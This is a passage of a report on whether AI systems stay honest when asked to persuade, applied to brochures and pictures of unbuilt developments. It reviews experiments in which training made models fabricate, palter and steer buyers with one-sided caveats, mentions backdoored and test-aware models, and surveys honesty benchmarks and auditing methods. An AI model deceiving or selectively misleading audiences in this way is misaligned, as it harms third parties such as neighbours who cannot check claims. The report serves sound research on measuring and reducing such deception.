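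Many people will never read the label, just as hardly anyone in the Norfolk wind farm study noticed the viewing instructions. If the empty shops or the loading bay could change someone's decision, they need to appear in a separate picture or in a few large words on the main one. The full list should still be available for people who want to check.

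## Do AI systems stay honest when asked to persuade?

A developer who has to publish a list of assumptions may ask an AI system to write both the list and the brochure. The list will help readers only if the system describes the scheme's weak points as readily as its strong ones. Experiments since 2025 suggest that AI systems do not reliably do this. How often they invent facts varies greatly with the model, the task and how much information the model has about what it is selling. One-sided selection of facts is more consistent, and it occurs even in models that rarely invent anything.

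### Training on an audience's approval

A company can improve a model that writes sales pitches by showing the pitches to customers and training the model on the ones they prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this also makes the model less truthful. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pitches from descriptions of real electronic goods on Amazon. For each product, 20 customers simulated with GPT-4o-mini chose between two pitches. One training method used only the winning pitches. The other also trained the model to predict what the customers had thought of both. GPT-4o then checked new pitches against the original descriptions.

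The pitches for a watch case show how the wording changed:

| Version of the model | What the pitch says the case is made of |
|---|---|
| Before training | Nothing |
| Trained on winning pitches | "high-quality materials" |
| Also trained on customers' thoughts | "soft and flexible silicone material" |

The original description does not mention silicone. The case may be silicone, but the model had no evidence for saying so, much like the developer who advertised full shops and happened to be right. The model's instructions also required it to stay truthful.

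Misrepresentations remained uncommon. The share of Llama's pitches containing one rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the first method and 2.60% with the second, at most about three more per thousand. Its pitches beat those of the untrained version in about 56% of contests, and human judges preferred them at a similar rate. El and Zou's headline result combines a 6.3% gain in sales from the first method with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the second. Qwen's misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the first method, although its sales barely improved. A company could therefore end up with a less truthful model that sells little better.

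The effect can be much larger when a model lacks the relevant fact. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8B before and after training on feedback about users' immediate satisfaction. In a simulated shop, customers asked the assistant about a feature they wanted. The assistant had information that the product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way.

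| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The last row is the closest to a proposal. If nobody has decided whether a block will have balconies, a model trained this way might well tell a buyer that it will have them. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. These beliefs changed much less than its claims, which suggests that the training weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told customers. The result comes from a small model trained mainly to please, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

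### Why rewarding belief change favours misleading strategies

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, examined why persuasion training has this effect. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for a conviction. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward was:

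reward = μ₃ − μ₀

Here μ₀ is the probability of conviction the juror gives at the start, and μ₃ is the probability after the third turn. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.7, whether the argument uses the evidence or an invented witness.

After 100 training steps, the prosecutors had become far more persuasive. With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 0.1, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. But the prosecutors also fabricated more claims, going from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication was most common against the stubborn juror, occurring in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials when the smaller model trained against a neutral juror. This is worrying for contested proposals, whose audiences often start out opposed.

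After the courtroom training, Qwen3-8B also made more than twice as many fabricated claims as before in tasks outside that training. In one of these tasks, a seller had to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features whose true values the researchers knew.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 courtroom arguments to find out which tactics worked, adjusting for the strength of each case and how they had prompted the model. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their beliefs were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, as were some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was legitimate, so training could reinforce whichever tactics the model found easiest.

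The prosecutors also became worse at recognising fabrications as training progressed. When the researchers asked them whether invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them. The error rate was higher still when the question came in the middle of an argument. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to a mistake than a lie, although it would mislead a juror either way.

The juror in these trials was a language model, and people may respond differently. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. In one test, a model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

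Persuasion and inaccuracy tended to rise together. Telling models to use facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. But with the facts-and-evidence instruction, only 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. This is most likely because people respond to specific facts, and a model that has to supply many of them gets more wrong. A request for a vivid, detailed account of an unfinished project also requires a model to supply many specifics.

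### Praise for one side, caveats for the other

More capable models can persuade without inventing much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans to choose an e-book from a catalogue of real titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

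When a model only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when the researchers told the model to promote them. The table shows how the models described sponsored books differently from the others.

| Technique | Difference in use for sponsored books (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | +96 |
| Appeals to the reader's own tastes | +65 |
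| Embellishment | +43 |
| Appeals to the book's popularity | +33 |
| Outright fabrication | +3 |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 |
| Flat, brief description | −42 |

Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. The models were giving warnings according to who had paid. When they were not told to persuade, they described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way.

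How the models described the other books may have mattered more than how they praised the sponsored ones. Caveats about the other books had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book, followed by dull descriptions. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this does not prove that the caveats caused the choices. Few participants noticed the steering. On average, participants scored 17.9% on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books. A warning and a "Sponsored" label raised this to 35.1%, but 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant drop.

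This kind of selection is especially harmful in depictions of proposals, because caveats are often the only sign that something is undecided. A developer might ask for a leaflet comparing the six-storey block with keeping the site as a car park. The leaflet describes the planned courtyard at length and says the car park "faces an uncertain future". Both statements may be true, but the block's future is at least as uncertain. Because only the car park gets a caveat, the block seems more certain than the plans support, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

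A book buyer can also read reviews or abandon a bad book after a chapter. The neighbours cannot try out the courtyard before the hearing, so they are less likely to discover what the leaflet left out.

Liang and colleagues measured the harm from *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before the satisfaction training, paltering and unverified claims did similar damage to the quality of customers' purchases. After the training, paltering did about two-thirds more damage than unverified claims.

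Models also tend to mislead more than they lie when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading but technically true claim, and 2 withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both parties' price limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one exchange, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a "fair price".

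These scores should be read with the setting in mind, since people expect a seller to hide the lowest acceptable price. They also depend on the judge, because a second model, GLM 5.2, classed more statements as outright lies. Misleading the other side did not bring better deals. The agents with less information usually got the better price, partly because they opened with tougher offers. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise profit, it generally struck better deals and its honesty score fell, by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. After one version of the training, the average sale price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer.

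### Telling a model to be honest

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding an instruction such as "be truthful" helped little in a simulated marketplace. The AI merchants were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features, along with its rivals' listings, before writing its own listing. The researchers measured the share of added features that the product's full record did not support.

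With a standard honesty instruction and pressure to compete, merchants fabricated between 63% and 80% of the features they added. Yang and colleagues then told merchants to win at all costs and tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a strict command, an ethical appeal and a checklist. With these wordings, merchants fabricated between 43% and 93% of the added features, compared with 82% to 99% without any honesty instruction. Only a warning that fabrication would damage the merchant's reputation helped substantially. It lowered the share to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but left Gemma at 81% and Llama at 72%.

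The AI merchants in this marketplace routinely fabricated claims, while the AI booksellers rarely did. The booksellers were newer models, and the merchants faced rivals selling nearly identical goods. The merchants also had only a partial record and a reason to fill the gaps, whereas the booksellers could draw on a full description of each title. Together with Liang and colleagues' finding about unknown features, this suggests that missing facts are a major cause of fabrication, though no single experiment separates that cause from the others.

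A requester can therefore supply the drawings, the shadow study and a list of undecided points, instead of just adding "be honest" to a one-line prompt. This should reduce invented details in text. It would do less to prevent one-sided selection of facts, since the booksellers had the descriptions and most of their warnings were still about the unsponsored books.

### Advising a buyer and representing a seller

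A model's assigned role also affects what it writes. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes an adviser, who helps a buyer decide and may recommend buying nothing, from a seller's representative, who tries to move the buyer towards a purchase. Tannenbaum gave GPT-5-nano the same invented product facts as a seller's representative and as a general assistant. Of the five scenarios with complete results, the model proposed a next step, such as a trial or a booking, in all five as representative and in two as assistant. It picked the right product three times in each role. As representative, it offered in four scenarios to do things it had no means of doing, such as shipping a cable, compared with two as assistant.

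In one scenario, a buyer said they might outgrow an office after six months. The representative recommended a cheaper 24-month contract, while the assistant explained the trade-off without recommending an option. Five scenarios are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to a specialist AI sales agent. Still, the example shows how advice can be bad for the buyer even when every fact about the contract is correct.

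Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger test, in which they told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The person misled by an AI depiction may not be the user who requested it. A shopper talking to an assistant is both the user and the person it might mislead, so the shopper can ask questions and the assistant's duty to its user protects the right person. When a developer asks for a brochure, the neighbours are the ones who might be misled, and they are not part of the conversation. An assistant loyal to its user then in effect represents the developer. Telling the developer which details it invented would not help the neighbours unless the developer passed that information on.

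### Which remedies worked?

Wei and colleagues tested several ways to keep their courtroom models honest while still teaching them to persuade. One was a penalty for each misleading or coercive tactic:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3n

Here n is the number of different prohibited tactics that another model finds in the argument. Using one cancels out a gain of 30 percentage points in the juror's belief. The figures below are for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, in that order.

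| Remedy | Prohibited tactics | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions defining good and bad tactics | Down 6% and 14% at first, but the benefit faded in training | Training still rewarded belief change alone |
| Extra training to spot fabricated claims | Almost no change | Training still rewarded belief change |
| Instructions and penalty | Down 57% and 55% | Up 27% and 26% |
| Instructions, penalty and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Down 72% and 61% | Up 31% and 49% |

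The last combination improved both honesty and persuasion, although persuasion rose less than when the researchers rewarded belief change alone. The most surprising result is in the second row, where the models learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly but kept producing them. A developer therefore can't assume that a system able to identify a balcony as invented will leave it out.

The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion. That is a limitation for brochures and pictures, which rarely threaten anyone but can easily distort.

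Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity that distinguished honest answers from lies. Without retraining the model, they strengthened the honest side of this pattern while the model sold a product with known flaws to a simulated buyer. The model became more honest and sold less, but it sold more at a given level of honesty than when the researchers relied on prompts.

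Yang and colleagues tried to make fabrication unprofitable. Their marketplace lowered a merchant's rating when complaints exceeded the level honest sellers would get by mistake, and punished highly rated merchants more severely because buyers question them less. After a merchant's rating fell, the marketplace also sent it a reminder to reconsider what it had changed. With a lasting version of this reminder, fabrication fell to 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma, and honest sellers lost no sales.

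This depends on buyers receiving the product and complaining. Neighbours may wait five years to see a block built, by which time the developer may have sold it, and voters never see the results of a policy they rejected. *RLHS* (2025) collects users' feedback after showing them how their purchase turned out, and people rated the resulting assistant more highly than one trained on immediate reactions. For a proposal, whose outcome is not yet known, a trainer would have to simulate the outcome from a forecast, and the feedback would only be as good as that forecast.

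### Do these findings apply to proposals?

Most of these experiments used products, prices or court records with fixed facts, so the researchers had a complete list of what was true and could use it to label claims as fabricated. A proposal has no such list, which makes some of their measures hard to apply. Under the courtroom rule, any claim outside the evidence is a fabrication, so nearly every window in a generated street view would count as one. The marketplace rule is more lenient, because a merchant who correctly guesses a hidden feature has not fabricated it. Neither rule has a separate category for details that are still undecided, such as the design of a façade.

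The political experiment came closest to testing text about an untried policy. But Hackenburg and colleagues scored claims that a fact-checker could assess, such as current waiting times. A confident prediction that a bill will halve waiting times by 2031 is much harder to score, although it may be the claim that persuades people.

Models will probably behave similarly or worse when they depict proposals. Proposals are full of the gaps that models seem prone to fill, and their audiences have few ways to check the depiction. The requester usually wants the proposal approved, so training a system on requesters' satisfaction would reward flattering depictions. Selective emphasis seems particularly likely to carry over, because a model can leave out a drawback whether or not the thing exists.

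There are also reasons to expect better behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals' products, and most buildings and policies have no near-identical competitor. A writer describing a proposal can also use phrases such as "could include", which don't belong in a listing for an existing phone case. Developers have released newer models since these studies, but those models may still have the problem. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

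The case is weaker for pictures because all the main experiments tested text. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) describes a test of whether commercial image generators turn false claims into believable pictures. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), human reviewers reject a generated advertisement if the product is the wrong size for the room, seems to float, or has an extra part that could mislead buyers. Those checks are useful for a product that already exists, such as a lamp, but they would not catch an unrealistically quiet street in a picture of a correctly sized, unbuilt apartment block.

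An image generator may also mislead without any persuasive aim, because the sunny weather and attractive passers-by in its pictures can come from defaults that apply to every request. A chatbot that rewrites the request before sending it to the generator could add a persuasive aim, for example by expanding "a convincing picture for the neighbours" into a prompt for golden light and happy families. The text experiments are most relevant to this rewriting step, because it is where a language model chooses what to emphasise and what to leave out.

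## How can honesty about things that do not yet exist be measured?

Most honesty tests for AI systems compare an answer with a known fact or with what the model believes. Neither comparison works well for a picture of a façade whose design is undecided, because there is no fact yet and the model may have no belief about it. An auditor can still compare the picture with the information it was based on, which already exists, and ask viewers how certain the picture made them about the design.

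### Statements and beliefs

The simplest tests score a model's answers to factual questions. They measure knowledge as much as honesty, because a model loses marks for sincere mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the model's belief is consistent. A second model extracts the claim from each answer. The tested model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the fact, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief.

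The researchers kept only examples in which the false claim was clearly refutable and nothing suggested the scenario was fictional or hypothetical. They also avoided matters of opinion. These filters make sense for a test of lying, because without them a false answer might reflect doubt or play-acting. But they exclude most of what matters in a depiction of a proposal, such as the claim that a block will have balconies, which nobody can refute while the architect is still deciding.

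The scoring also makes the benchmark unsuitable for undecided details. Ren and colleagues don't count a statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model with no consistent belief about the balconies could promise them to every buyer and score as well as a model that admitted it didn't know. The benchmark also doesn't count lies of omission, so a leaflet that left out a loading bay would pass.

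One group of examples is closer to a developer's brochure. The model's instructions give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. An auditor could adapt this by giving a model the drawings for an eight-storey block and asking for text that makes the building sound low. The test would catch a model that wrote "six storeys", but not one that invented details missing from the drawings.

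Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to report two things about each answer: how likely it was to be correct (belief, b) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment, c). Each runs from 0 to 1, and the gap between them is:

Γ = c − b

In one set of scenarios, the researchers told the model Qwen3-32B to give false answers that seemed honest. Among the answers they classed as deceptive, average commitment was 0.44 and average belief 0.07. When they also told it to express as much certainty as possible, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief fell slightly, to 0.05. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

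This approach can extend to the future, because a model can put a probability on an event before it happens. An auditor could ask a chatbot how likely the shops are to be full and compare the answer with how firmly it promises full shops in its brochure. However, the model's belief may be wrong. Asad and colleagues also tested models trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and two of these models reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. A chatbot that believed new shops always prosper would likewise show no gap between its belief and its brochure, even while misleading the neighbours. An image generator that cannot answer questions could not report a belief for the auditor to compare.

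The researchers used a second model with a written rubric to decide which answers were deceptive. The rubric exempts transparent persuasion and false content that is clearly presented to its intended audience as fiction, satire or a hypothetical. A poster headed "What if Irving Street looked like this?" would probably be exempt. But an answer still counts as deceptive if it helps present something as true to somebody else when the user knows it is false. That rule suits brochures, where the requester knows what is invented and the audience does not. The rubric also requires evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead, so the summer sunshine that a generator routinely adds would not count as deceptive, no matter how many people it misled.

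### Comparing a claim with its basis

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, avoids the need to establish belief or intention. It starts with a "reference basis", the facts and documents that the auditor treats as true for the test. It then examines what the AI system conveys as true, whether by statement, implication or omission. A claim is unreliable if it conflicts with the basis or conveys more certainty or verification than the basis supports.

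The auditor can check a claim against its basis without knowing the future, because both exist on the day of the test. The last row below is one of the researchers' examples, and the other rows apply their rule to the six-storey block.

| Basis | What the system writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six storeys | "A five-storey building" | Conflicts with the basis |
| Balconies undecided | "Every flat has a balcony" | Too certain, even if the architect later adds balconies |
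| Balconies undecided | "Flats may have balconies, but this is undecided" | Acceptable |
| Approval depends on a safety review | "The plan is approved" | Misleading omission |

The test excludes clearly signalled fiction and hypotheses, as well as errors too small to matter. A specific, consistent caveat can keep a statement from counting as a commitment. A later correction does not cancel an earlier misrepresentation.

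This is close to the working test for misleading depictions set out earlier, but it would need two changes before an auditor could use it for pictures of proposals. Fogliato and colleagues define a material error by its effect on the user. The people misled by a brochure are usually its readers, so an auditor would need to judge the effect on them. Fogliato and colleagues also scored only written conversations, so an auditor would need to extend the scoring to images.

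Their results show how much a score can depend on which model assigns it. They ran 120 conversations with each of three AI systems, then had the same three models judge all the conversations against ten criteria. The table shows the percentage of conversations that passed.

| System tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
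| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored their own conversations highest, and no ranking of the three systems held under every judge. The two judges also disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations in the first row, even though their scores there differ by only two points. A claim that one system is more honest than another therefore means little unless it holds under several reasonable judges.

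The number of criteria also matters, because a conversation had to meet every applicable criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly fails each criterion with probability α, and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly failing an honest response on k criteria is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If an auditor applied the same rule to pictures with 40 separate elements, a judge with a 1% error rate per element would wrongly fail about 33% of honest pictures. Reporting the errors for each element would be better than passing or failing the whole picture.

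### Testing a model against written rules

If an AI company publishes rules for how its models should behave, an auditor can also test whether the models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split three companies' rules into 118 statements. For each statement, a model proposed situations in which the rule would matter and wrote prompts to test it, and the researchers selected 20 of those prompts. They collected answers from 16 models and used models as judges of whether each answer followed the rule. The main measure was whether a company's model followed the company's rules, as judged by a model from the same company.

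Anthropic scored 0.816 on this measure, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. The companies have since replaced the models tested, but the method is still useful, and one of the examples involves a claim about the future. OpenAI's rules called for "rational optimism". When a student who had failed an exam asked for encouragement, GPT-4.1 broke this rule by making unrealistic guarantees, and the judge could see that without knowing how the student would do on the next exam.

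A badly worded rule can produce a misleading score. Another OpenAI rule required the model to add a disclaimer and give only generic advice in dangerous situations. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although the rule was meant to prevent harm and CPR could save a life. A rule such as "disclose every invented detail" could fail in a similar way. A judge might pass a brochure with sixty disclosures in tiny type and fail one that prominently disclosed only the three details that matter. Even with a well-worded rule, the auditor would not know what viewers believed after seeing the picture.

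### How advertising surveys measure an impression

American courts often rely on consumer surveys to find out what an advertisement conveys. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), part of a manual for judges, explains the standard design. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the disputed advertisement or a control version without the disputed material, then ask both groups the same questions. If 40% of those shown the disputed advertisement and 8% of the control group believe the false claim, the advertisement accounts for the 32-percentage-point difference, within sampling error.

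Subtracting the control group's confusion rate from the test group's accounts for people who guess or who already held the mistaken belief. In one trademark case, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group were confused, leaving a net figure of 25.4%. A control group also helps with leading questions, since both groups answer them.

The control version should match the original in every way except the feature being tested. To find out what busy shopfronts add to a picture, for example, a researcher should show the control group the same street with the shopfronts blank. Replacing the picture with a paragraph of text would show the effect of the whole picture, but not which part caused it. Diamond and colleagues suggest using more than one control group when several features might be responsible.

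According to the National Law Review, survey questions should ask what the advertisement says about a product, not what respondents believe about it. Researchers still need a control group, because people often cannot tell where an impression came from.

Courts have no fixed percentage at which an advertisement becomes misleading. When a company sues a competitor over an implied claim, it has to show that a "not insubstantial number of consumers" hold the false belief, according to the Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook's *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*. Three cases give a sense of the range:

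- **16.0% or 17.3%** was enough in a dispute over a pregnancy test, as the appeal judgment in FindLaw's *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GMBH* records.
- **18%** of people in a survey thought that Havana Club rum, made in Puerto Rico, came from Cuba or had Cuban ingredients, according to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*. The challenge still failed, because the label said "Puerto Rican Rum".
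- **26% to 31%** took an advertisement to mean that a mouthwash could replace dental floss, and a court stopped the campaign, according to Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys a New Battle* (2012).

A result in the high teens can therefore be enough, but a judge may still decide that a clear label outweighs the survey.

The pregnancy test case also shows that subtraction can hide mistakes people already made. Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from a woman's last period, about two weeks before ovulation, but the test estimated the weeks since ovulation. Some buyers thought the two counts were the same. The manufacturer argued that the survey had not separated confusion caused by the packaging from this existing mistake. The judges accepted that buyers might have made the mistake before they saw the packaging, but upheld the finding because the manufacturer knew about the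 mistake and had taken no effective steps to correct it.

A developer could exploit a common mistake in the same way. Suppose most neighbours wrongly assume that new street trees arrive fully grown. A picture of mature trees might add little to that belief, so subtracting the control group's answers would make the picture look harmless. An auditor should therefore compare viewers' answers with both the basis and the control group's answers.

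### A worked example

An auditor could combine these methods as follows. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

The first step is to write a brief that lists which facts are known and which are still open. For example, the brief might describe a proposed six-storey block with four shops at street level and a loading bay on the side street. The developer has not chosen the façade material or signed any tenants. In 30 of 50 comparable developments, every shop had a tenant within a year of opening.

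**2. The auditor asks the AI system for the depiction.** The prompt contains the brief and a request for "a convincing picture for the neighbours, with a caption". The auditor runs it ten times, because a developer could do the same and publish the most flattering result. Repetition can also reveal more dishonesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of Ren and colleagues' examples when they ran each prompt once, and lied at least once in 42.1% when they ran each prompt ten times.

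**3. The next step is to sort what the picture shows.** A *specified* element appears in the brief, an *inferred* element follows from it with reasonable confidence, and an *invented* element does neither.

| Element in the picture | What the brief contains | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Six storeys | Six storeys | Specified |
| Height of about 20 metres | Six storeys, but no height | Inferred |
| Brick façade | Material undecided | Invented |
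| Four shop units | Four shops | Specified |
| Customers in every shop | No tenants yet | Invented |
| A cat on a windowsill | Nothing | Invented |

The auditor also lists anything that contradicts the brief and any important omissions, such as the loading bay. The number of invented elements is not a score in itself, because it counts harmless ones like the cat the same as ones that may do harm, like the customers.

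**4. Material features.** The auditor asks a separate group of residents which features would affect whether they objected. Suppose they choose the shops and the façade.

**5. Survey two groups.** The auditor randomly splits 400 other residents into two groups of 200. Both read the same neutral description, including the record of the 50 comparable developments. One group also sees the picture and its caption. Everyone then answers the question "Going by this material, how likely is it that every shop will have a tenant within a year of opening?"

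**6. Compare the answers with each other and with the basis.**

| | Average estimate that every shop will have a tenant |
|---|---|
| People who saw the picture | 85% |
| People who read only the text | 62% |
| What the basis supports (30 of 50) | 60% |

The picture and caption raised the estimate by 85 − 62 = 23 percentage points. Viewers ended up 85 − 60 = 25 points above what the basis supports, including two points already present in the text group.

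If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the 23-point difference is about 5 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The text group's 2-point excess is within its own margin of about 3.5 points. With only 50 comparable developments, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, but 85% is still well above that range, so the picture fails on this point.

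The auditor needs a different question for the façade, because the basis gives no probability that it will be brick. The auditor can ask, "Has the developer chosen the façade material?" The correct answer is no. If 48% of the people who saw the picture say yes, compared with 11% of the text group, the picture gave a net 37% of viewers a false belief about the present. Unlike the 25-point gap in average estimates, this result is in the same form as the figures in the court cases. The auditor should decide before the survey how large a gap or percentage counts as a failure.

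The auditor could add a third group that sees the picture without the description, as people often do on social media. A fourth group could see the same picture with empty shopfronts, which would show whether the customers caused the higher estimate.

### Where the measurement could go wrong

The result depends heavily on who chooses the basis for comparison. A developer might compare the block only with developments on busy shopping streets, where 80% filled all their shops, so that the picture overstates the chances by only 5 points. An opponent might choose struggling streets, where the rate was 40%, and the same picture would overstate them by 45 points. The developer's own forecast would be no safer as a basis, given how far rail passenger forecasts have exceeded actual use. The auditor should choose the comparison before seeing the picture, publish the reasons, and repeat the calculation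 with other defensible choices. Failing under all of them is much stronger evidence that a picture is misleading than failing under only one.

AI judges could make the third step much cheaper, but they may miss important details. Fogliato and colleagues found large disagreements even when the judges had a written transcript to check. When judging a picture, an AI must first notice each element, and it may share the generator's assumptions. If both treat sunshine and full-grown trees as normal, the judge may not list them as inventions. Using a judge from another company might help, though models trained on similar pictures could miss the same details.

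People should therefore check a sample of the AI judge's work. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples and found that their automated results agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. Human coding can be unreliable too. In a dispute over orange juice that Diamond and colleagues describe, one side's expert concluded from survey answers that 43% of respondents thought the juice was portrayed as fresh-squeezed, but the court read the same answers and counted no more than 15%. An auditor should use at least two coders who don't know which system made the picture, and should publish the answers.

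A model may also behave better if it recognises a test, which is why Ren and colleagues avoided obvious placeholders such as "ABC Company". A tidy brief with a heading for "open facts" makes the test easy to recognise, because few developers write that way and the heading shows what the auditor is looking for. An auditor could hide the same facts in a realistic planning statement and a chain of emails, then compare the results with those from the tidy brief. A large difference would suggest that the system recognised the test or had trouble finding the open points in a long document. Both problems would matter to the neighbours, but each would need a different remedy.

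The survey also costs too much to run on every picture. An auditor might instead survey people about a few dozen pictures and use the results to check whether a cheaper automated score predicts which pictures mislead. The people surveyed should match the real audience, since those who read drawings for a living may take a rendering less literally than the neighbours.

Finally, the protocol cannot show whether the 60% estimate was right. One finished building would not show this either, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time. An auditor would need many proposals with similar estimates, and would have to wait years to see whether about six in ten came true. By then the company would probably have replaced the AI system.

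A quicker check uses old proposals that developers have since built. The auditor gives the system only the documents available before construction and compares its depictions with the finished buildings, much as Downes and Lange did with conventional renderings. This works only if the model's training data did not include information about the finished building. The safest choices are projects completed after the training data ends, although there may be few of them for a new model.

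## What should an AI system do when asked for a persuasive picture of a proposal?

An AI system has to decide what to draw when it receives the request, often knowing little about the site or the audience. A survey can show that a picture misled the neighbours, but only after the picture exists. Planning and advertising rules mostly place duties on the people who use a picture, so the system's own rules come largely from the company that built it.

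OpenAI has published detailed rules for its models, but they cover honesty, uncertainty and political persuasion in general terms, so applying them to a picture of an unbuilt block takes some inference.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can override a system rule. Instructions from software companies that build products on the models rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines have the least authority, and context alone can override them.

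Honesty ranks fairly low in OpenAI's Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI reasons that this requirement keeps the change "transparent and legible".

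That reasoning holds when the person who gives the instruction also relies on the answer. A property developer who types "show all four shops open, although we have no tenants" knows what is false about the picture, but the neighbours don't, because they never see the instruction.

The 2025 rules also require a model to handle open-ended requests by making a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking non-trivial questions where appropriate. It should consider third parties' plausible preferences when interpreting an instruction. A one-sentence request for a building leaves nearly everything open, so a natural reading of the rules is that the model should at least mention the assumptions that matter.

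OpenAI has updated the rules several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the rules are now organised around five values and that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now covers a model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Another value, care, covers the people a task affects and the relevant professional norms. Neighbours at a consultation are clearly affected, and the landscape profession's guidance on pictures could count as a professional norm.

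However, the new values may not stop a developer from ordering a false detail. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles.

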